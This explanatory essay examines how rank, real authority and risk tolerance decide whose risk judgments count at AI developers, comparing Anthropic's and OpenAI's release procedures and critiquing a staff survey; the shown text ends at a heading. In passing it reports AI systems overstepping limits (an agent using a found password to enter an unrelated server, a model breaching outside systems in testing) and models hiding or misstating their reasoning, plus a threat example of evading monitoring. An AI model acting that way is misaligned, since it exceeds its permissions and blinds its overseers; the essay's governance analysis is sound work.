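# How organizational rank shapes whose risk judgments count inside AI developers

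## What does it mean for a risk judgment to count inside an AI company?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangers such as helping with weapons, breaking into computer networks and taking actions nobody asked for. Testers, researchers, engineers and managers all form risk judgments, which are views about how dangerous a model is and what the company should do about it. Most of these people don't decide what the company trains, uses and releases, so their judgments can only have an effect by influencing someone who does. A judgment counts to the extent that the decision would have been different if the person had judged differently. Being heard is therefore not enough, and an overruled judgment can still count if it changed part of the decision.

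Suppose Ruth tests models at an AI company, and Owen, an executive three levels above her, approves releases. Ruth has spent two weeks testing a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself, which the company plans to release on Thursday. In 4 of 600 long trials, the agent found a password in a file and used it to enter a server unrelated to its task. She puts the chance that the model does serious harm within a year of release at 2%, and writes a note saying the company should hold it back. Owen reads the note on Tuesday night. He has been through six launches and knows what the monitoring on the live product picks up. He thinks her 2% estimate is about right, and he releases the model.

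Ruth lost. Whether her judgment counted is harder to say.

### Rank, expertise and closeness to the evidence

Rank is a person's place in the chain of command, and Owen outranks Ruth. Expertise is knowledge of the subject. Someone else at the company may have more of it than either of them, such as a security researcher who has worked on stolen passwords for ten years but has never opened Ruth's logs. Closeness to the evidence means having seen the raw material. Ruth is closer because she read the four transcripts, while Owen read only a page about them.

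People who study dangerous work have long warned against treating rank as a stand-in for the other two. In *Deferring to Expertise in a High-Reliability Laboratory*, Astion tells hospital laboratories that the most senior person in an emergency may not know the most about the work. According to a summary of Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) in a document from Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, reliable systems let decisions "migrate" to the people with the expertise to make them, especially when events move fast. This advice only partly fits a release decision. In a laboratory emergency, one person may have the knowledge that matters. In the release decision, that knowledge is split between Ruth, who knows what the agent did in her trials, and Owen, who knows what the live monitoring would catch, which Ruth may never have seen.

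The positions of the other people involved in a release are just as unequal. Evaluators like Ruth test models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* does this work and also prepares evidence for decision-makers in government and industry. Safety researchers study why models misbehave and how to train or contain them. On-call engineers take turns answering alarms from running systems. They may be the first to see a real incident yet have no part in the written assessment. Product leads know the customers and are responsible for the launch date. Executives make the release decision, and a board of directors oversees them.

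Outside assessors have no rank in the company, and they see what the company lets them see. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from serving as an external reviewer. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with evaluators who sit inside it and have access like an employee's. This brings the evaluators closer to the evidence, but the company still makes the decision.

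### Formal and real authority

Owen's signature gives him formal authority, the right to make the decision under the company's rules. Real authority is actual influence over the decision, and it often belongs to whoever has the information. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) introduced this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, with a small mathematical model of a boss and a subordinate choosing a project.

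A boss and a subordinate can each spend effort finding out which project is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss finds out, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves whatever he proposes, because choosing without knowing could be worse. If neither finds out, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose Owen, the boss, looks properly into one launch in five, and his staff work out the answer in three cases out of four. The staff then effectively decide 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of launches, even though Owen signs every one that goes ahead.

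The more a boss's aims match her subordinate's, the less she gains by informing herself. Aghion and Tirole write α for the share of her best payoff that she can expect from his favourite project. By informing herself, she gains 1 − αe of that best payoff. With e at 0.75, she gains 0.25 if their aims match exactly (α = 1) and 0.7 if α = 0.4. Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the subordinate, because both leave the boss less time to find out. Aghion and Tirole give the example of the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once the document arrives. Owen is in nearly the same position when he reads on Tuesday night for a Thursday launch.

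Two features of a model release fit Aghion and Tirole's theory badly. First, Owen has more than one subordinate. The product lead proposes a launch and Ruth proposes a delay, and if Owen is too busy to look into it himself, real authority goes to whichever of them he relies on. Second, the theory assumes that no project goes ahead when both sides are uninformed. A company with a scheduled launch may instead release unless somebody gives a reason to stop, which would put the burden on Ruth to prove danger rather than on the product lead to prove safety.

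Anthropic's and OpenAI's written procedures separate expertise from formal authority. At Anthropic, subject-matter experts draft the company's assessment of its risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company does next. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. The group's members are themselves OpenAI leaders, so they have rank as well as whatever expertise they bring. How much real authority the drafters and advisers have depends on how much the chief executive knows from other sources, which no procedure records.

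### Risk estimate and risk tolerance

Ruth and Owen agree on the 2%. What they disagree about is whether 2% is too much. A risk estimate is the probability and size of the harm a person expects, apart from what they would accept. Risk tolerance is how much expected harm they will accept for a given benefit. A simple rule ties the two together: release if the probability of harm times its cost is below the benefit. Dividing both sides by the cost of the harm turns this into a limit:

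release if p < benefit ÷ cost of harm

Ruth values the harm at 100 times the benefit of releasing, so her limit is 1/100, or 1%. The 2% estimate is above that limit, so she blocks the release. Owen values the same harm at 20 times the benefit, so his limit is 1/20, or 5%, and he releases. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and they can disagree about the release without either thinking the other misread the logs.

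More testing may not resolve their disagreement. It would do that only if it moved their shared estimate below 1%, where both would favor release, or above 5%, where both would favor blocking it. If they instead shared a limit of 1% but disagreed on the estimate, one saying 0.5% and the other 3%, more testing would be the right thing to ask for. The two disagreements look alike from the outside, because a tester who says "this is too dangerous" may mean that harm is likely or that even a small chance of it is too much.

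Forecasters call this rule the cost-loss problem: protection is worthwhile when the probability of a loss exceeds the cost of protection divided by the size of the loss. *Wait and See* (Tan, 2026) studies a version in which the danger grows at random over many stages and the owner decides at each one whether to act or wait. The best policy is still to act once the probability of failure passes a critical threshold. That supports having a limit, but where it should lie depends on the costs and benefits that someone enters into the calculation.

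*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical, highly uncertain decisions because it struggles with harms nobody can quantify and with effects on the public. The warning applies to Ruth's 100 and Owen's 20. Each number mixes a factual guess about how many people the harm would reach with a value judgment, and neither specifies whether the benefit weighed against that harm is revenue to the company or help to its customers.

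Amodei has another objection, to the picture of AI risk as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He argues that developers can change the odds, so the question is how to build as well as whether. The rule can take this in if it compares more than two options. Say that two months of extra work would cut the chance of harm from 2% to 0.5% and cost a tenth of the benefit. With the full benefit set at 1:

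| Option | Chance of harm | Value to Ruth | Value to Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2% | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Fix, then release | 0.5% | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Never release | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Both now prefer the delay, though their tolerances haven't changed. A choice limited to release or no release can therefore create a deadlock that a third option would resolve, so whoever draws up the list of options also has some authority.

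The choice of baseline matters as much. Suppose a rival already sells a similar agent, and the chance of this harm is 1.5% even if Ruth's company doesn't release its own. The company's release then adds only half a percentage point, which is under Ruth's limit, so she approves it. Ziosi and colleagues call this added risk marginal risk, and they warn that if every developer measures itself against the others, total risk can climb without any one developer's figure looking bad. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

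Other dangerous industries state how much risk they accept. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and the British nuclear standard, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which call for certain safeguards once a model can do a certain dangerous thing. These thresholds stand in for a limit on risk but don't give the probability or amount of harm the company accepts. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the assessors gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance and asked it to state the most risk it would accept in each area. They noted that the company will operate with some tolerance whether or not it publishes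 one.

Anthropic's policy at least separates the two steps. It requires an overall risk assessment and, separately, a determination of whether the benefits justify the risks. The estimates are often in words rather than numbers. In its section headings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "very unlikely", and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". Such words would settle little for Ruth and Owen, because a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean under 1% and one who takes it to mean under 5% can both endorse the same statement.

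Employees' complaints mix disagreements about risk tolerance with disagreements about risk estimates. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some employees objected to the executives' risk tolerance, fearing they would choose profits over safety, while others objected to their risk estimates, thinking they had lost touch with how severe the risks are. The sources are anonymous and nobody counted the colleagues who disagree with them, so the report establishes that the dispute exists but offers little evidence of how widespread it is. Spokespeople for both companies responded that safety work might slow releases.

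Executives sometimes oppose release too. Six days after that report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described an essay in which Amodei announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training models by reward) after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. An outsider cannot tell from the pauses alone whether estimates of risk had risen or tolerance for it had fallen.

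### Four points at which a judgment can fail to count

**The judgment is never formed.** Ruth might have run out of time after 100 trials and seen nothing. Or she might not have tried hard. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate puts in less effort when the boss is more likely to step in, because the work benefits the subordinate mainly when their own proposal goes through. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal AI models sometimes hide their reasoning or write out a misleading version of it, which leaves an evaluator with less to judge from.

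**The judgment is never voiced.** Fear is a familiar explanation, and the usual remedy is psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment. Aghion and Tirole give a reason that doesn't depend on fear. Helping the boss investigate makes her more likely to choose for herself. The subordinate gains from that only if β, the share of his own best outcome that he can expect from her choice, is larger than e, his chance of having an answer of his own. Suppose a product lead knows of a near-miss, his e is 0.75, and his boss, Owen, would leave him half of what he wants if informed. His β is then 0.5, which is less than e, so he keeps quiet even if he isn't afraid of anyone.

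**It is not believed.** Owen might have read Ruth's 2% and privately revised it to 0.1%, perhaps because her last three warnings came to nothing. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith model the effect of ignored warnings by adding a compliance rate q, the probability that anyone acts on a warning, to the cost-loss problem. By Ruth's valuation, releasing carries an expected harm of 2 and holding back forgoes a benefit of 1. If Owen acts on one warning in four, the expected loss with a warning is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75. It would be 2 with no warning and 1 with full compliance, so the warning achieves only a quarter of the reduction it could have. Because q measures only whether someone acts, a low value may mean that Owen doubts Ruth or that he believes her and releases anyway.

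**It is believed and outweighed.** Owen accepted Ruth's estimate of 2%, compared it with his own limit of 5% and released the agent. Her estimate counted, because at 6% his limit would have led him to hold the model back. Her own tolerance for risk did not count, since the agent would still have gone out on Thursday if her limit had been 1% or even 0.01%. If Owen had disbelieved her, he would have released it at 6% as well. Ruth can't know whether he believed her unless he wrote down his limit before he read her note.

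## Who has the formal power to decide that a model is too dangerous?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make the final decision about a model's risks. At OpenAI, the leadership decides on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). A tester like Ruth can advise but cannot block a release. The companies differ in who besides the decision-makers sees her objection, and in whether anyone above them can reverse the decision.

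Each company wrote its own rules. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with similar policies by early 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these policies.

### How a risk assessment moves through Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the overall danger from its models, every three to six months. Each report goes through four steps:

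1. Subject-matter experts inside the company assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff comment. The company asks them to look especially for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report together with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will train and deploy.
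4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management with oversight powers.

The request for comments is mostly about risk estimates, so it is less suited to objections about risk tolerance. If the draft estimates a 0.5% chance of harm and Ruth estimates 2% from her logs, she has found a gap in the analysis, which is what the company asked for. If she accepts the 2% but thinks that is too much risk, she isn't disputing the analysis. She can still object, because the report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

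Nobody has to answer Ruth either. The drafters may use comments to improve the report, but the policy doesn't require them to explain why they didn't use one. Anthropic does have to investigate reports that someone broke the policy, but releasing a model that Ruth considers too dangerous doesn't necessarily break it.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make the decision together, and the policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it and decides what it means where it is unclear. The chief executive and the RSO control most decisions made under the policy, but the board must approve any change to it, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

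Those decisions leave a lot of room for judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the company's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Employees who lack the authority to make such a decision can therefore still supply most of the evidence for it.

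At least 200 employees see the full report. Everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with a few passages removed. Until July 2026 they too were entitled to the full text, but Anthropic narrowed access because the company was growing and some information was too sensitive to share that widely. The change matters because Anthropic relies partly on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides something important. If Ruth doesn't have full access, she cannot check the removed passages.

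Anthropic has sometimes published its reviewers' assessments. With *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), it published an internal review by two named employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and an independent review by METR. It also showed METR and its own Stress-Testing Team the passages it was withholding from the public and asked whether it was right to withhold them (Anthropic, 2025). The current policy sends internal comments to the board and the LTBT but does not commit the company to publishing them. The August 2026 report does include a review by Claude, Anthropic's model, of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

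### When Anthropic's board has to approve

For most Risk Reports, the board and the LTBT learn of the decision after the chief executive and the RSO have made it. The policy gives them no specific power to reverse it, although a company's board can ordinarily overrule or replace its chief executive. But if marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report.

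In the case of Ruth's coding agent, who must approve the report depends on how the executives justify the risk. Suppose again that a rival's similar agent already brings the chance of harm to 1.5%, and that releasing Ruth's agent would raise it to 2%. If the executives share Ruth's limit of 1%, they cannot justify a 2% risk in itself, so they argue that their release adds only half a percentage point. This argument from marginal risk needs the approval of the board and the LTBT. If they share Owen's limit of 5%, they find 2% acceptable without mentioning the rival and can approve the report themselves.

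The rule therefore does more to restrain cautious executives than risk-tolerant ones. It does guard against every developer excusing itself by pointing at the others. But whether a model with the same test results needs the board's approval can depend on how much risk the executives accept. The RSO, who interprets the policy, also has a large say in whether a comparison with competitors played a "major role".

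Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval to deploy any model above a certain capability level, so that the board's involvement would not depend on the executives' reasoning. They think this would make the company more accountable with fairly little burden. Someone would still have to judge whether a model had reached that level, which Anthropic has found increasingly hard.

The LTBT's one other way to test a decision is to request an outside review of a Risk Report, which it has been able to do since April 2026. Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the LTBT had not requested a review of the August report and urged it to do so next time. Without a request, Anthropic has to commission a review only if the report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public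 version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

Even then, the review may come too late to affect the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Ordinarily, the executives have already approved the report by then. Anthropic wants to move toward finishing outside reviews before the board and the LTBT finish theirs, but has not committed to doing so. Williams and Freund conclude that for now the company "will effectively be grading its own homework", though they came to view the new policy more favorably as they studied it.

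### Releases between reports

Ruth's launch is on Thursday, and the next Risk Report may be months away. Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Ruth found her four transcripts the day after that date, the current report could come out 30 days later without them, and the next could be another six months away. About seven months could pass before the company had to account for them in a Risk Report.

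Anthropic fills part of this gap with separate analyses of individual models. It must publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy sets out steps for collecting comments and informing the board for Risk Reports, but not for these analyses. If Ruth's agent is only slightly better than its predecessor, even the separate analysis isn't required. The policy's main remaining safeguard before launch is then the RSO's duty to approve relevant deployments.

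Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy left executives less discretion, at least on paper. The company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, because an escape clause let it lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old rule gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt.

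Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It also promises a delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Otherwise, the company can choose whether to delay.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on November 30 that Amodei, the company's chief executive, had delayed the first stage of training its newest model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. An executive can evidently stop work on a model even when no threshold requires it. An employee who wants work stopped often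 has no rule to invoke and so has to persuade the executives.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's rules come mainly from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a replacement (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But OpenAI still used the framework to assess its model Astra in September.

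OpenAI staff prepare one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's announcement of its updated Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads both, assesses the remaining risk and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

The SAG has real power at an earlier stage, when it reviews and approves the company's threat models, which describe how an AI's abilities could lead to severe harm. In this framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A single stolen password falls far below that threshold. Ruth would have to show that her four transcripts were signs of something much larger, such as a model that could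 break into well-defended networks by itself.

In April 2025 the SAG's chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. According to Obsolete, a freelance journalist's AI newsletter, the group's leaders served one-year terms and the framework did not name the group's members. A spokesperson said that Agarwal's work included "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards were necessary. A former employee complained that information about safety procedures was hard to get even inside the company: "I could never really tell what we had promised". That is one person's experience from before the current framework, but Ruth can't point out that a release breaks a commitment if she doesn't know what the company committed to.

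The board committee has become more independent since OpenAI created it in May 2024. Its original members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and several of the company's technical and safety leaders. By September Altman had left, and Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was to lead it. The Verge's Peters reported that month that the committee would have the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns, and that company leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can therefore stop the leadership from launching a model, but it depends at least partly on the leadership for the information it needs to decide whether to do so. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the leadership may have real authority even though the committee has formal authority.

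In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* added a requirement that the company document why it accepts the remaining risk from a model, and note the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform this record "as available and appropriate". The framework explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, and it covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

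This comes close to asking Owen to write down his limit. Ruth's agent misused a password in 4 of 600 trials, or about 0.7%. Suppose Owen records that the release is acceptable as long as the rate stays below 1%. If a later test finds 12 cases in 600, or 2%, Ruth can show that his own reason for releasing the model no longer applies. That would be much harder to show if he had written a vaguer condition, such as "unless the risk changes significantly".

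The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach that level, in cybersecurity, and described stronger safeguards for its release. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A Critical rating is therefore burdensome, but OpenAI assigns the rating and specifies the safeguards that end the halt, so the rule restrains its leaders only as far as they apply it strictly.

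### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Preparedness team for catastrophic risks. Under the original framework, the team was responsible for research, evaluations and forecasts, and for combining the results into regular reports to the SAG. It also gathered proposals for safeguards from the rest of the company. Its role was already changing by April 2025, when a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work.

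In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. But an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that the team still existed. The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two accounts largely agree about who does the work but disagree about whether those people still form a team.

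OpenAI called the reorganization streamlining. Its president, Greg Brockman, also gave a safety reason, which CTech quoted: "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". There is a good case for integration. The Next Web acknowledged that a separate risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. Members of a separate team may also be further from the evidence than the engineers who build the model. A risk researcher who sits next to those engineers may hear about a strange result on the day it happens.

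The main objection is that no single team now assesses all the risks together. In an example from the Preparedness Framework, a model that is good at hacking and can also act for long periods without direction might get around OpenAI's monitoring, and the company could then lose its ability to track every other risk. A specialist in hacking and a specialist in autonomy might each consider their half of the problem manageable. Jain or the SAG could still recognize the combined risk, but only if both specialists report their halves.

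Critics also worry about independence. The Next Web argued that senior people inside the teams that ship the product now decide whether a model is dangerous. Jan Leike, who led another OpenAI safety team before resigning in 2024, accused the company of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". OpenAI's reply that the research leaders report to the head of safety addresses part of this worry. The rest depends on who sets their deadlines, reviews their performance and can tell them to stop testing. The arrangement may keep much of the old team's independence if Jain has these powers, but if a manager responsible for the launch has them, someone who reports an unwelcome finding could be penalized.

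OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August, after the reported breakup, which shows that the company could still hold back a model. But it did not say who made the decision, so the pause is weak evidence that the reorganized assessors have much influence.

According to thezvi, Elon Musk said that his company xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. thezvi objected that a company needs one even though the people who build its models should also think about safety. Making everyone responsible also does not settle who writes a model's risk assessment or who has the right to stop its release.

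### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Subject-matter experts | Specialists in each area of risk |
| Who reviews the assessment | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | The SAG |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the RSO | The company's leadership |
| Is staff advice binding? | No | No, the leadership can reject the SAG's recommendation |
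| What must be in writing | The assessment and the reasons for accepting the risk | The reasons for accepting the risk, and when they might stop holding |
| What reaches the board | The decision, the Risk Report and the internal comments | Briefings from the leadership |
| Who above the executives can intervene | The board and the LTBT, whose approval is needed if marginal risk plays a major role | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch |

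Anthropic has the clearer route for disagreement to reach the board, because its policy requires internal comments to be sent along with the report. The policy does not specify their form, however, so if forty employees comment, the board might receive all forty comments or a one-page summary. If an employee writes that the company should hold the model back and the summary records only "some concerns about credential use", the board will not learn from it what she recommended. Anthropic could close this gap by requiring that the board receive comments in the employees' own words.

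OpenAI's board committee has the advantage in timing because it can intervene before a launch, but it gets its account from the people whose decision it is checking. Anthropic's board may read what Ruth actually wrote, but usually after the chief executive and the RSO have decided.

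## How do AI companies ask their staff how dangerous a model is?

Ruth can comment on a draft risk assessment, but a company can also ask its staff before writing one. Anthropic did this in early 2026, when it surveyed 16 technical staff and relied on the results to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. METR later agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

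### Why Anthropic relied on a survey

A model would cross the threshold if it could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic worries that a model able to do AI research could speed up progress until the company's ways of assessing and containing risk no longer work. It also treats this ability as an early sign that a model could do research in other fields or act on its own.

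Anthropic used to check for this with automated tests of skills that a researcher needs. A model that failed them was clearly below the threshold, but a model that passed had not necessarily crossed it. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. The model made it 427 times as fast with an experimental set of tools, and 190 times as fast with the standard set. On a collection of small research tasks, it scored 0.61, just above the 0.6 cutoff below which Anthropic could have ruled out the danger. The company concluded that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence.

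A model can do well on such tests and still do poorly at a junior researcher's job, which requires working for weeks on problems that nobody has fully specified. People who use the model every day are well placed to notice whether it can do that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the report on tests and safety findings published with the model, argues that measuring effects on the company's own research could be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks.

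Anthropic asked the 16 whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It told them to assume improvements in the model's tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it act and keep track of its work. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, but this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Heavy users know the model best, but their work may be unusually easy to automate.

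The card does not state the respondents' seniority, which matters for this question because an entry-level researcher would be judging whether the model could replace them. A manager may know better what the company expects of a new researcher but may have spent less time with the model.

The question was also about ability, which is only part of a risk estimate. Ruth could truthfully answer that her coding agent is unlikely to replace a junior researcher, but Anthropic would not learn from her answer that the agent misused a password in four transcripts, or how much risk she would accept.

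### Sixteen answers and one missing "no"

At first, 11 of the 16 said such a replacement was unlikely within three months, 3 said it was likely and 2 said it was already possible. Nearly a third therefore gave answers suggesting that the model was at or near the threshold.

Several of these five had given other answers that seemed to contradict this one. Some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or said that it sped up their own work very little. Anthropic contacted all five directly and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

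That was inaccurate. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short. The company thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them as a no. METR (2026) called the miscount a significant issue in its original review, but removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. By METR's count, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

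One missing answer is weak evidence about the model. But an executive who reads that nobody thought the model met the threshold has no reason to look for a dissenter. If Owen reads "15 of 16", he can at least ask what the other person thinks.

The respondents' comments were more informative than the count because they identified specific weaknesses that Anthropic can look for again in the next model. Some thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and that with some human help it sometimes finished a week of a junior researcher's work in less than a day. But they also found that it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases.

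It is hard to say whether the five worried answers could have changed the decision, because Anthropic set no cut-off beforehand. It said only that it would expect a model past the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all of its areas of work. The original 5 of 16 (31%) would have fallen just short of a cut-off of one third, so the follow-up would have made no difference. If the cut-off had been a quarter, those private conversations would have determined the result.

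The survey mattered less at the time of release than this suggests. A model past the threshold needed a level of security that Anthropic was already applying to Opus 4.6, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misalignment to acceptable levels. Anthropic called its case that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and chose to publish a report on those risks anyway. The survey mattered more in the February Risk Report, where Anthropic used it to help show that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

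### Why questioning only the worried respondents lowers the count

Suppose 60% of respondents change their answer when someone at the company asks them about it, whether or not it was right. Of five worried respondents, an average of three will change their answers and two will stay worried. That would happen even if all five had been right, so the fall from five to two is not evidence about the model.

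Meanwhile, nobody questions the other eleven. Perhaps two of them imagined a harder threshold than the company meant and would switch to "likely" if someone explained it. Questioning everyone would then leave four worried people instead of two. In general, if k of n people give a worried answer, a share f of them would switch when questioned, and a share g of the others would switch the opposite way, the expected counts are:

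worried respondents questioned only: k × (1 − f)

everyone questioned: k × (1 − f) + (n − k) × g

The count in the first line can never be higher than k, however many worried people there are among the rest.

In Anthropic's survey, four of the five respondents changed their answers and one never answered directly. If each had a 60% chance of changing their answer regardless of the truth, at least four would do so about 34% of the time. The outcome is therefore equally compatible with questioning that swayed people regardless of the truth and with Anthropic's explanation that the respondents had misunderstood the threshold or reconsidered.

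METR rated the one-sided follow-up a minor issue. It was concerned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these five, although it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. The system card doesn't identify who contacted them, and a message from an executive would probably feel different from a teammate's.

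Anthropic had good reason to question people whose answers seemed inconsistent, but it could have checked all 16 forms for contradictions. Someone who answered "unlikely" but reported that the model does a week of their work in a day would deserve a message too. Contacting a few of the eleven at random would have taken little more effort.

### What else was wrong with the question

METR considered the range of possible answers a more serious problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would all have chosen it whether they each thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%, so Anthropic could have reported the same result in either case.

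The difference could decide a release. Suppose a model past the threshold would cause serious harm one time in 20. A 40% chance that the model has passed it would then mean a 2% chance of serious harm, and Ruth would block the release while Owen would approve it. A 0.1% chance would mean a 0.005% chance of serious harm, and both would approve. They could not have learned from the survey which of these situations they were in.

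The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", referring to AI Safety Level 4, a stricter set of safeguards, and told respondents in the opening that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR didn't think it was inappropriate to state the purpose, but thought the title and opening could make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out. It also thought the table's label might lead them to understate what the model could do.

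The Risk Report also left out the word "modest," which the form had used to describe improvements to the scaffolding. Respondents who doubted that modest improvements would be enough had not ruled out larger ones, so the report slightly overstated what they had said.

METR also considered 16 answers too few, though it rated this a minor problem. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random, it could easily have missed a substantial minority. If 17% of all technical staff believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

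### METR's verdict and its proposed fixes

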